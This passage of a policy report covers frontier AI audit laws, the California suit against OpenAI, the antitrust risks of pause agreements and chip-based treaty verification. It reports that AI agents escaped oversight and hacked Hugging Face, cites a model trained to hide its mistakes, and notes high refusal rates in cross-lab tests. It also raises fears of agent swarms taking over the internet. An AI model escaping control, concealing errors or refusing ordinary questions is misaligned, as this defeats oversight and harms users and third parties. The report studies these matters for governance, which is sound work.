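Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, is one of the few laws that require an outsider to check a frontier developer. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. If a certifier were too lenient, the people harmed could lose a legal remedy as well as the protection of a proper check. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require auditors to register with the state and let the public report their misconduct. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, reports that Virginia ordered a study of the model in April 2026 and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May.

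The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it does not require them to hire an outside evaluator. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign commit to bringing in independent evaluators unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter because there are few qualified evaluators.

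The White House Accord has much less force, because each signatory can choose its own auditor and nobody can fine it for choosing badly.

The table compares the European and US federal measures.

| | Who is covered | What is checked | Who appoints the outsider | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No outsider required, though the European Commission can appoint experts | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
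| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | The model's systemic risks | The developer | 2025 | None of its own, but breaking it makes compliance with the Act harder to show |
| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Safety practices | The company | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | Whether safety measures keep catastrophic risk acceptable | Verifiers need a government licence | Not law | In the June draft, court orders or penalties sought by attorneys general |

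### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad draft AI law in June 2026 and later split it into parts. The frontier safety part became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that an independent organisation would have to decide whether a developer's safety measures were rigorous enough. Developers would also have to publish information about their models and report safety incidents. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

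The government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom (2026) praised this design but wanted officials to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

The main proposals differ most on who can stop a release. Under the June draft, a verifier that found an imminent threat would notify the attorneys general of the US and participating states, who could ask a court for an order. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter a release when an outside assessment finds unacceptable risk. OpenAI's plan, also from around June, gives the government only an advisory role and lets each developer hire its own auditor. We therefore can't infer much from OpenAI's support for compulsory audits about how independent an auditor it would accept.

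The bill has moved slowly. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The most disputed provision in the June draft would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build models. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be federalised. If so, a weaker or stronger federal audit requirement could replace the one in Illinois.

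By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewritten bill would override only state laws that are less strict. The new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

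Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Frank Pallone is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). This improves the prospects for a stricter bill, but Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. President Trump, who has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", could also veto it.

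### California's suit against OpenAI

California is meanwhile using its existing laws. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

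In part of the case, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If the court accepts this argument, a developer could be liable for an unsupported safety claim even where no law requires an audit.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's business practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that he is seeking $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalty would be just $200,000. The court might count differently, for instance by the number of people misled,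 but the ordered changes and the loss of profits are likely to matter more to OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found. Its spokesman pointed to the company's published reports, including an independent one, and to stronger safeguards. The court has not yet tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

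The case also shows how hard it is for a state to get evidence after an incident. Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. The complaint describes the response as little more than public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Bonta can ask a judge to order fuller disclosure, which no private evaluator can do under the November agreements. However, his office relies partly on what OpenAI has admitted about losing control of its agents. Other companies may conclude that disclosing less is safer, unless the law requires them to report such incidents.

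### What government institutes can add

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can do some work that private evaluators cannot. Their staff can use classified information, for example to judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is correct or whether a hostile state already uses a hacking technique. They can privately warn the agencies responsible for defence, health or power grids about a danger, and they don't need developers as customers. A government could also have its institute write standards or supervise private auditors. The June draft in Congress would have the US centre license verifiers and set the safety outcomes that developers must achieve. Anthropic's plan would also have the centre set those outcomes, while OpenAI would have it set only the audit methods.

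But both institutes have so far tested models largely under agreements with developers. The UK institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, and it could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. It also depends on developers for technical help and timely notice of releases. If an institute criticised a company too harshly, the company could give it less time to test the next model or provide an older version of it.

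The European AI Office has a stronger legal position. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Office still has to find people who can do the evaluations, which is partly why it pays METR for advice.

Public institutes also answer to politicians. A government that has praised the industry's self-policing, or that buys the models for its own agencies, may not welcome a report that one of them is unsafe. Private evaluators such as METR can publish a conclusion that embarrasses a minister, so an institute should supplement them rather than replace them, for example by checking classified claims that METR is not cleared to see.

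### Could compulsory audits help large firms or become a formality?

Compulsory audits might protect the largest developers from competition. Suppose a thorough audit cost $10 million. That would be about 0.05% of spending for a company that spends $19 billion a year on AI infrastructure, but 10% for a start-up that spends $100 million. A shortage of auditors could add to the large companies' advantage, because they could book the few good auditors in advance and leave smaller rivals waiting to release their models.

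The FRONTIER Act answers part of this objection by making a company's duties depend on its size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, who says that not every developer should face the same rules. But exempting smaller firms can miss capable models, since a small company can train one cheaply on the outputs of a larger model. It would be better to exempt developers of any size whose models are clearly far from dangerous, and to have a common fund pay for audits of the other small developers.

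The concern that audits will become a formality is more serious. Enron's audit was compulsory, so a legal requirement does not by itself make an auditor thorough. The TÜV model has failed too. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the manufacturer PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had audited the company's quality system for years, as European law required, but largely by reviewing documents and making visits that PIP knew about in advance. Unlike the boiler owners' association of 1865, TÜV Rheinland was working for a manufacturer that had chosen and paid it.

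A law on AI audits could repeat this mistake. If licensed verifiers compete for developers' business, a developer can look for a lenient one, and that verifier may lose its licence too late to prevent harm. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. Verifiers can also interpret "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk" generously unless someone defines the phrase.

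Lawmakers could reduce these dangers by having a public body assign the verifier and by requiring the verifier to test models with its own methods, sometimes without notice. A government institute could repeat a random sample of audits each year and publish how often it reached a different conclusion.

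## What keeps AI companies from cooperating on safety

A careful audit of one developer does not stop a less careful rival from building an equally dangerous model. Developers could reduce that risk by sharing safety findings, testing each other's models, or agreeing to slow or stop some of their work. They already share some findings and have tried cross-testing, and trade secrets are the main obstacle to doing more. No group of frontier developers has announced a binding agreement to slow down. Each would fear falling behind the others, and the agreement might be illegal.

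### Sharing findings and testing rivals' models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. If one company finds a new way around its safeguards, it can warn the others before attackers use it against them, and it loses little by doing so.

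Other findings are harder to share. A report that a particular reward had taught a model to hide its mistakes would help other developers avoid the error, but it would also reveal how the company trains its models. Confidentiality agreements offer limited protection, because a rival's engineers cannot forget what they have read. The Forum or an outside evaluator could pass on a warning without describing the training method, but the warning would be harder to act on without that detail.

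In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the tests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more errors. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests.

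A rival company has expertise and equipment that few outside evaluators have, but it also has an interest in the result. It gains customers if it finds faults, but it may hold back if the other company is testing its models at the same time. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, neither gave the other access to its unreleased models or training records. Just before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking terms that forbid using it to build competing products, but kept access open for safety testing.

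### Pause or race

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause a dangerous line of work. The table uses invented numbers to show what each outcome is worth to them, with company A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or pause. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by pausing. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that tens of thousands of people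 signed it but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

An enforced agreement changes the calculation. Suppose an inspector detects a company that breaks the pause with probability *d*, and the company then loses *F*. Racing while the other company pauses is now worth 4 − *dF* on average, so pausing is the better reply when

3 > 4 − *dF*, or *dF* > 1

With a penalty of 5, the inspector has to catch more than 20% of violations. If the inspector catches only 10%, the penalty has to exceed 10. When the expected penalty, *dF*, exceeds 1, 1 − *dF* is below 0, so pausing is also the better reply to a company that races, provided the penalty still applies. But if the agreement lapses as soon as one side breaks it, the other side will race too.

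The problem is different if racing alone is worth less to a company than a joint pause. The company might value racing alone at 2 instead of 4 because a recklessly built model could cause a disaster that harms its maker too. It would then prefer to pause if it knew the other company would, but would still race against a company that raced. If it thinks the other will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so it should pause when *q* is above one half. No penalty is necessary, and an evaluator who could confirm that the other company had stopped might be enough.

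Companies may disagree about which of these situations they are in, because they have no shared measure of risk. An executive who thinks a disaster is very unlikely will value racing alone at close to 4, and one who fears a disaster will value it lower. The companies would also have to agree on when to pause. In an essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A trigger based on ability would be hard to apply to a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose abilities METR could not measure robustly.

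Investors make it harder for a company to pause alone. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. Those valuations depend on rapid growth, which a company would struggle to promise if it stopped improving its models. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told Clubic that companies sometimes seek regulation out of caution, because they don't feel they have the financial markets' approval. If a rule bound every company, an executive could slow down without having to explain why competitors had not.

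Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to promise to pause alone. The company used to pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge committed Anthropic to the outcome worth 0 in the table, so rivals had reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep it. The new policy is easier to believe, but it offers the least protection when the race is close. By June, Anthropic was saying that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

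### Amodei's proposal and his rivals' replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of misaligned agents can do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm, running on a future model, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The actual attack did little economic harm.

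Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. They can learn a great deal from current models, so he believes even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he means that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. He does not mean that companies should halt training.

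His plan has three steps. The first is embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has begun to let in. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the second step could include capability checkpoints. For instance, if a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, it would have to pass specified alignment checks before its developer trained or released it further. Companies could also limit training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

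The leaders of three rival companies responded favourably the same day, but they did not all commit to the same thing. Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and promised to admit evaluators, which OpenAI has since done on narrower terms. Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model from the public would not address Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly.

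Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. According to Clubic, he argued that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because customers will never buy a dangerous product. This incentive works for faults that customers notice and suffer from, but much less well when the victims are outsiders, as Hugging Face was.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He still relies on competition to spread good practice. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice,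 he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Verification could in principle satisfy Amodei if he objects only to pausing alone, but not if he thinks the benefits of AI are too great to delay.

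### Why the law treats a slowdown differently

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the justification, including price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output. A pause is legally much riskier than an exchange of warnings about security flaws, because competitors who agree to develop or release less replace some of their competition with a joint decision. Exchanging warnings leaves them free to compete as hard as before.

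A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a professional association that banned competitive bidding by engineers, arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and competitors could not overrule that decision by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

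Some specialists are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophic risk promote competition and increase output. He thinks they are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which courts can accept a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Bergmayer suggests that the companies should have emphasised common safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight expects a court to view joint investment in safety research more favourably if each company still sets its own timetable. Separate timetables would reduce the legal risk but leave each company free to race.

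European law has a similar effect through different rules. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty lists agreements that limit production or technical development among those it prohibits. If an agreement's object is to restrict competition, the European Commission need not prove that it had that effect. The companies can still defend the agreement, but they must prove that it brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable and that substantial competition remains. A safety pause might meet these conditions.

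The Commission has already fined several carmakers that worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Clubic puts the fines at about $1 billion. The case shows that AI companies could be penalized for agreeing on a safety standard and promising not to exceed it. It does not show that a pause would be illegal, because a pause is meant to protect the public, whereas the carmakers' agreement harmed it.

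#### The 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause work on any model that fails. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. They would resume once they had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. No group of developers is known to have adopted the scheme, but Felstead uses different versions of it to show how the legal risk grows as developers make stronger commitments to each other.

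Companies that each decide for themselves whether to pause face little antitrust risk because they have no agreement, but a signed agreement to pause could be per se illegal. In an intermediate version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a signed agreement among the companies, although one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The features that would make the pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove that an agreement existed, as would *d* and *F* in the pause-or-race example.

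On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini brought a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public statements of 12 September, and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and Musk's remark that research would hardly slow makes this harder. Even so, the suit gives executives a reason to say less to one another about the pace of development.

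### What guidance or an exemption could permit

In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this as a model for AI, because warnings about AI vulnerabilities are also technical and need not include prices or business plans. The statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

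The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. By July they had not issued one, according to the newsletter aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge an arrangement to pause under the rule of reason. A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Neither would fully protect companies, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

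Congress could go further. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects some protection, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial for a pacing agreement. A proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. An exemption limited to sharing information would not legalise a pause.

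AI companies disagree about whether they need government help to discuss safety with each other. Amodei asked for government mediation or a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* notes that those talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a slowdown, which would explain much of the disagreement. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

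Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and the government could impose the penalty that a private agreement lacks. Amodei's November proposals are closer to this than to the waiver he sought in September. But a law takes time to pass, and Congress is moving slowly on the FRONTIER Act.

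### Whether coordination would protect the leaders

Many critics think the leading companies want rules that would keep competitors out. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, who objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules while exempt from antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

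Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. He added that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains. That is a fair reply to the claim that all regulation helps incumbents, but it doesn't settle whether a particular pacing agreement would help them.

A shared cap on the computing power used for training is better for competition than a shared limit on how fast it grows. Suppose the leader trains with twice as much computing power as its nearest rival. The leader keeps that twofold advantage if both may double their computing power each year, but the rival can catch up if both must stop at the leader's present level. However, Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. As they approached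 the cap, those developers would need to meet the same safety requirements.

The critics' strongest argument is that a company that helps choose a safety threshold can favour one that its own model passes and a competitor's fails. Leading companies should supply evidence and technical advice, but a public body should choose the threshold and publish its reasons. Smaller developers should be able to challenge the threshold.

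## Checking whether another state keeps to a limit

A public body can set a safety threshold for companies in its own country and send inspectors to enforce it, but it has no such power over another state's data centres, some of which may be military. If two states agreed on a shared limit, each would need evidence that the other was complying. Most proposals for collecting that evidence start with AI chips.

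### Why inspectors would count chips

Frontier AI depends on computing power, electricity, data, code and skilled people, and inspectors could in theory track any of these. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US think tank RAND, that inspectors could account for AI chips, which supply the computing power, with less intrusion than for the alternatives. Code fits on a memory stick, researchers can carry ideas in their heads, and electricity has many other uses. Chips are physical objects, frontier developers need thousands of them for months at a time, and only a few companies make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of plants that fabricate the most advanced chips at fewer than 20.

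Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. There are tens of thousands of data centres, probably only a small fraction of which hold AI chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

### How long a forbidden training run would take

Suppose the limit is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The H100, an AI chip that the US company Nvidia launched in 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. With 100,000 H100s, the speed is

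100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second

and the time needed to reach the limit is

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 145 days.

Training the model with 10,000 chips would take about four years, by which time it would probably be out of date. A state that wanted to break the limit quickly would therefore have to hide a very large number of chips. At the price of $30,000 a chip that Baker and colleagues use, 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that these chips would draw about 70 megawatts (MW), or roughly 150 MW with the servers and network around them.

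These figures change as technology improves. If a new chip were two and a half times as fast, 40,000 of them could do the same work in 145 days, so specialists often count in "H100-equivalents" instead of chips. Better algorithms are a harder problem because they reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. If that number halved every year, after three years a developer could get the same ability from about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could perform in six months. To keep developers from reaching the same abilities, states would have to lower the limit repeatedly, and their inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

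How hard a limit is to check also depends on how high it is set. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI between states. Four of them would prohibit training above a stated amount of compute, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Breaking the highest of these limits would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months, while 100 H100s, which would fit in a 12-metre container, could break the lowest in the same time.

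### What each method can show

Baker and colleagues give inspectors four tasks: to confirm that a state has described its declared computing work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that the state has no large hidden clusters. The table compares the main methods. Its intrusiveness column follows *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) for registers, location checks and inspections.

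| Method | What it shows | What it misses | How intrusive | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Who should have which chips | Forged papers, resales, older chips | Low | Partly; no central register exists |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a working chip is | Chips in storage, and what any chip computes | Low | As a prototype; Nvidia is building a version |
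| Data-centre inspections | Which chips are at a site | Undeclared sites | High | Yes |
| Limits on connections between chips | That chips cannot easily join a large training run | Work within one small group of chips | Moderate; no access to code | Feasible with minor changes to existing equipment |
| Checks on what a cluster computed | Whether declared work is genuine and complete | Undeclared sites | High, unless technology protects secrets | No |
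| Satellite images and power data | Large sites that may be data centres | Small or disguised sites | Low for satellites | Yes, above about 10 MW |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any violation | Small, loyal teams | Moderate | Yes, but with uncertain results |

### Finding out where the chips are

A register would list the owner and location of each chip. Scher and Thiergart think states could set one up in under a year. Auditors could compare its entries with invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate such checks as weak, because companies can forge documents and a chip may pass through several distributors and resellers before it reaches a user.

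A better test is to ask to see some of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government pick serial numbers at random and give the owners abroad 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. If 5% of the registered chips had gone missing, a request for 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. This wouldn't disrupt a data centre much, since its staff already replace chips that fail. But a chip could still arrive on time from a forbidden site a few hours away, and a government with its own aircraft might meet the deadline more easily than a smuggler.

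Inspectors could also locate chips remotely. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Internet traffic is usually slower, and a server that adjusts for this can underestimate the distance if the chip's owner uses an unusually fast private line. Someone who extracted the secret key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

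In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that such checks would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected the checks to take two to four years to prepare, but Avellar and Grunewald now estimate about one year. Technical progress explains some of the difference. The rest is probably because Avellar and Grunewald are mainly concerned with smuggling, while Scher and Thiergart assume a powerful state that could spend billions on cheating.

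Visiting a site is the most reliable way to find out which chips are there. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras that show whether anyone moves chips between visits. They should not rely on labels alone, because labels can be copied. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace equipment that had already gone to China. Inspectors can guard against this by checking that the machines work and having a sample of the chips cryptographically sign a message. Video inspections are cheaper, but a dishonest operator could send AI-generated images, so the inspector should give unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack.

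Even a perfect count at every declared site can miss a secret programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, used to rely heavily on routine checks of individual sites, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It now considers a much broader range of information about each state. States that inspect data centres would need to do the same.

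### Finding out what the chips are doing

An inspector cannot tell from the chips' location whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. One way to reduce this problem is to restrict the connections between chips, which large training runs rely on. In these runs, groups of chips process different examples, calculate how the model's weights should change, and regularly exchange those corrections. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. Each group could still serve customers, because sending text takes very little bandwidth.

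An example with invented numbers shows why this could work. Suppose a group produces 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and each takes up 200 bytes with its packaging, so the group needs an outside link of 20 megabytes a second. The corrections for a model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, come to one terabyte. Sending them once over that link would take about 14 hours, and a training run may need many thousands of exchanges. But if the developer compressed the corrections a hundredfold and exchanged them only once every 100 steps, the delay would average 5 seconds per step. Researchers are working on such methods, so a speed limit that works now may be too high in a few years. A lower limit would hamper legitimate services that send images or video.

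The restriction also does not limit work inside a single group. A group of 128 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, which exceeds the lowest limit in the eight proposals.

To enforce a limit more precisely, inspectors would have to audit the computing itself. The operator would log every job, including the checkpoint, dataset and program used to produce each new checkpoint in a training run. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen segments of the run on chips they trust, and if the log is accurate, they should get nearly the same results. They would then check whether the logged jobs account for all the chips' working time. Power meters and other sensors would help, because a cluster running secret jobs would use more electricity than its logged work requires.

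Such accounts will always have a margin of error. If inspectors could not tell whether a state had accounted for 95% or 100% of the work done on 100,000 H100s, it could secretly use the equivalent of 5,000 chips. In a year those would perform about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That would be tolerable under a limit of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but it would be six times the limit of 10<sup>25</sup> in one of the proposals.

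Inspectors also need to know that the operator has not changed the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a device that sits on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. It calculates short fingerprints, called hashes, of all the data that enters or leaves. Inspectors receive only the hashes, which do not reveal the data. They can then pick a hash and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had altered the data, it would no longer match the hash. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

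An operator could also try to hide messages in the timing of data or in rarely used parts of its format, so the device rewrites both. A simple optical splitter lets the operator confirm that inspectors receive only hashes. The device is meant to make it infeasible to send out the results of a forbidden job secretly, though it does not stop the job from running. This works only if inspectors have made sure the site has no other cable or transmitter. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That is cheap for something states might rely on, but the device is so far only a design.

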